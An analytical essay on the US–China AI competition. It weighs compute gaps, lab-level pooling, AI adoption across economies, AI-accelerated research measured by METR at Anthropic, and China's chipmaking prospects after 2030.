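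Leading in one way doesn't guarantee leading in another. A developer can keep its best model private, and a country can get rich from models that others invented. A small lead in models can also matter a lot militarily. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models on many tests but was far behind them in hacking.

### A hardware gap that keeps growing

McGuire argues that the American lead rests on compute alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Later estimates support him on hardware. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026.

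McGuire also assumes that frontier models will need ever more compute. He put the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so a frontier run three years later should have taken:

2 × 10^25 × 4.2³ ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 operations

The largest run on record in mid-2026 was a third of that, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took a fifteenth or less. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 33,000 H100e for 90 days, which is under 2% of the compute inside China. Final training runs are not yet too big for Chinese companies.

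Chinese models do not seem to be falling further behind, as they should be if a growing compute gap decided who has the best model. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that their lag shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. That is near the low end of the estimates, and the US government's own testers found a lag of eight months in April, but even that is shorter than the earlier 12–14 months.

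The best defence of McGuire's view is that chips take time to affect models. The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will mostly shape the models of 2027 and later, and until November Chinese companies could make up part of their shortage by renting computing power abroad. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* adds that a lack of chips slows each round of experiments, and that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be closing. Still, McGuire's view would be hard to defend if American compute grew faster for two more years and Chinese models were only six months behind at the end of 2028 on tests nobody could prepare for. One would first have to rule out large-scale smuggling as the explanation.

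A country's total computing power may matter less than how much it can gather for one laboratory. Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China only needs enough chips for a single laboratory to match the Americans. He thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, and perhaps later 300,000 to 500,000, but that this strategy would stop working once a single model required millions, possibly by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considered an extreme case for 2027 in which China pools almost all its compute and the United States barely pools any. The Chinese project would then use 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one 15–20%, so the American lead would be at most twofold.

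China hasn't pooled its compute in one laboratory. DeepSeek's known chips amount to about 2% of the compute inside the country. Pooling all the compute in China in April 2026 would have given one laboratory about as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and left none for the 380 million people who use ByteDance's chatbot.

### Equal models, unequal scale

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025 and thought this would matter less than people feared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product as good as its competitor's, but a competitor with ten lines can sell far more, try more designs and spread its costs over more units.

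Heim also asks readers to think of AI systems as virtual employees:

number of AI workers = compute available ÷ compute each worker needs

He wrote that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute and could therefore employ proportionally more AI workers, although the shares he charted, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio of 6.4. The ratio of AI workers also depends on efficiency. If Chinese models needed half as much compute per task as American ones, it would fall from 6.4 to 3.2, at least until American developers copied the savings.

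Chinese models nearly caught up in 2025, so Heim was somewhat early. The evidence for the rest of his argument is stronger. DeepSeek had to limit its free users in November 2026, and Anthropic paid $5 billion for compute at short notice because it had more customers than it could serve. Both companies could have done more business with more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about ten times as much from AI as six leading Chinese companies, partly because they charge more.

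In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Asia Society. That seems to contradict him, but these are mostly open models, like the one that 26 of Zhipu's competitors sold, so a Chinese model can be popular while running largely on American-owned chips. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around on price, and its figures don't include ChatGPT use.

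Heim thought that a shortage of compute would also limit China's influence abroad, because China would have few AI services or chips to export. A contributor to a Harvard Kennedy School discussion worries that DeepSeek and Huawei will build a joint system of models and chips and sell it across the developing world. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so this is mostly a worry about the 2030s, but the models are already spreading without the chips.

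Heim's view would look wrong if American data centres were half idle because companies couldn't find enough useful work for them. Compute would then no longer limit the use of AI, and more of it would be of little benefit to the United States.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks finding useful work for a technology is the hard part. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving for a long time, come into use in many industries, and depend on further inventions in those industries. For example, factories gained much more from electricity once their owners had reorganised them around it.

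Many scholars expect a country to rise by dominating a few new industries. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the winners of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely. He bases this on three cases:

- Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could install and adapt machines. Some of them learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.
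- Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every branch of manufacturing.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. American companies put computers to use across a much larger part of their economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

In Ding's account, the winners all had training systems that produced many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the effect on growth comes through a slow process.

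By this standard he expects the United States to do better than China. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, reports that over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese share, and that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun projects that use data to predict and improve their work. Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of China's past difficulties than of its use of AI today.

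Newer data are harder to interpret. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converted these shares into people:

United States: 26.3% of about 220 million ≈ 58 million  
China: 15.4% of about 977 million ≈ 150 million

The American share fits Ding's expectation, while China has 2.6 times as many users as the United States. Neither figure measures how much people get done with AI. In both, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who has reorganised a factory around AI, although Ding's theory is about the second kind of use.

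The Chinese government appears to agree with Ding about what matters. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in agents and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on compute and a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, but China is pursuing something else.

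*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects several objections to Ding's argument. Daniel Drezner argues that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that its benefits arrive decades later, too late to interest politicians. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which training systems work before the results are known. David Kang thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the US economy.

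Ding replies that researchers can estimate how general a technology is from the range of patents that mention it. He also rejects Kang's arithmetic, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. He prefers measures that combine the size of an economy with its output per person. Multiplying the two, with the United States at 1, gives:

Japan in the early 1990s: 0.71 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60  
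China now: 0.65 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10

Some people, especially military officers, will doubt a measure that rates China a sixth as strong as Japan was at its peak. Ding's theory is better suited to long-run productivity than to war, where a country might gain a lot from one very capable model that only a few people use.

AI also differs from the technologies in Ding's historical cases, such as the lathe, which a factory could use for decades after buying it. An AI model needs chips and electricity for every task, so a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy has to keep paying for compute, at home or abroad. Ding's and Heim's views are compatible on this point, because compute limits how much AI a country can use and skills determine how close it gets to that limit.

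A decade in which Chinese businesses adopted AI more widely than American ones, but Chinese productivity grew no faster than before, would count against Ding's argument. The argument would be refuted sooner if a country gained a decisive advantage from its best model before most of its companies had learned to use AI. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and reproduce itself. If AI can also do AI research, the changes Ding expects to take decades might take years.

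### When AI does the research

People who expect compute to matter more and more often rely on a feedback loop:

1. A developer uses its chips to run AI models that write code, set up experiments and analyse the results.
2. Its researchers get more done, so its next model is better.
3. The better model attracts more customers, and revenue grows.
4. The developer spends the revenue on more compute, which runs more AI researchers and more experiments.

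A loop like this widens a lead only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its rival. If American and Chinese compute both tripled every year, the ratio between them would stay the same.

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI then doubles its pace. If the Chinese developer gets no such help, a year later the lead is:

6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months of progress at the old pace

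But suppose the Chinese developer reaches the same level of AI six months later and gets the same speed-up. It makes 18 months of progress in that year, which leaves it 12 months behind at the old pace but only six at the new one. It is still six months behind, although each month of delay now represents twice as much progress. It falls further behind in time only if it can't use AI researchers as well as the leader does, most likely because it lacks the chips to run them and test their ideas.

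The best evidence on the first two steps comes from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period without AI's help.

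METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This suggests that a count of chips will miss a growing part of the difference between developers. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing and AI assistants need chips too.

Caution is warranted, partly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The tasks in the index are also easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI didn't cause all of the earlier gains either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributed the jump in ability of its Mythos Preview model to human research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said after METR's report that AI was speeding up the research but that it was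 hard to say exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The finding still surprised METR's own team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A company's target is much weaker evidence than METR's measurements, but it suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company that sees potential in using AI for AI research.

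Revenue has grown as the third step requires. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold on an annualised basis in early 2026. Anthropic's contracts for $900.9 billion of compute are the fourth step.

The loop may slow for several reasons. AI speeds up only part of the work. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Suppose they were right, but half of the time that research takes goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten:

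1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

Assistants that sped up their part of the work twelvefold would then less than double the overall pace, and even infinitely fast ones would only double it. The developer would need more chips to run more experiments at once. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

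The supply of chips also limits what money can buy. The United States already took 78% of the world's new compute in the first half of 2026, so even taking all of it would raise its share by only about a quarter. Beyond that, American developers can turn extra revenue into more compute only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers expand production. Revenue growth may slow as well, and competitors can copy published methods or distil the leader's models. Developers might also slow down on purpose, as Amodei called for in September with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although President Trump disagreed.

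For now, the loop is the strongest argument that compute will matter more than it has so far. But METR studied one American company, and no comparable study covers a Chinese developer. The argument would weaken if Anthropic's pace fell back to its old level in 2027 even as its researchers used more AI, or if DeepSeek sped up just as much with a small fraction of the chips.

### China after 2030

Critics of the export controls, such as Nvidia's Huang, think the controls will eventually defeat their own purpose by pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei. Brookings describes Beijing's incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Some people think China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, if by then it can make its own EUV machines and the United States is short of electricity.

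China has bypassed established technologies before. CSIS points out that its carmakers came to lead in electric vehicles without ever mastering the combustion engine. In the 1980s, many experts wrongly thought that printing chips with light was near its limit, and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays instead. But CSIS also relayed reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production with EUV in 2027, and the official target for even the first working chips is now 2028.

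Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. They acknowledged that the best Chinese chips had improved from a tenth of the speed of the best Western ones in 2018 to a third. Manufacturing and software were the larger problems. Over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had trained on Western hardware. Their forecast looks sound so far, but it doesn't cover the 2030s.

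Even with EUV, overtaking would take time. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for 2030 has Nvidia making about seven times as much compute as Huawei. If Huawei's output then doubled every year relative to Nvidia's:

7 ÷ 2³ ≈ 0.9

Huawei would pass Nvidia in yearly output around 2033, and China would take longer to pass the United States in total compute. Google's TPUs and any growth at Nvidia after 2028 would delay that further. China's surplus electricity would be a real advantage only if China caught up in this way.

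It is less clear that the controls drive China to make substitutes. Beijing identified AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan, years before the main controls. In 2026 it kept some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong after Washington had agreed to their sale. Since Beijing turned away chips it could have had, it would probably keep supporting Huawei even without the controls. The controls have probably brought Huawei more customers while depriving it of the machines and memory it needs to supply them.

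Whether that trade is worthwhile for the United States depends on how quickly AI produces large gains. If AI research speeds up enough to give the leader a decisive advantage before 2030, stronger Chinese chipmakers in 2033 will come too late to matter. If the gains take decades to spread, as Ding expects, a few years' head start matters much less, and a self-sufficient China does the United States more harm in the long run. The prediction that China will overtake would look doubtful if its factories still couldn't print chips with EUV in volume by about 2033. The claim that controls are driving Chinese companies to Huawei would be wrong if Washington lifted them and the companies kept switching just as fast.
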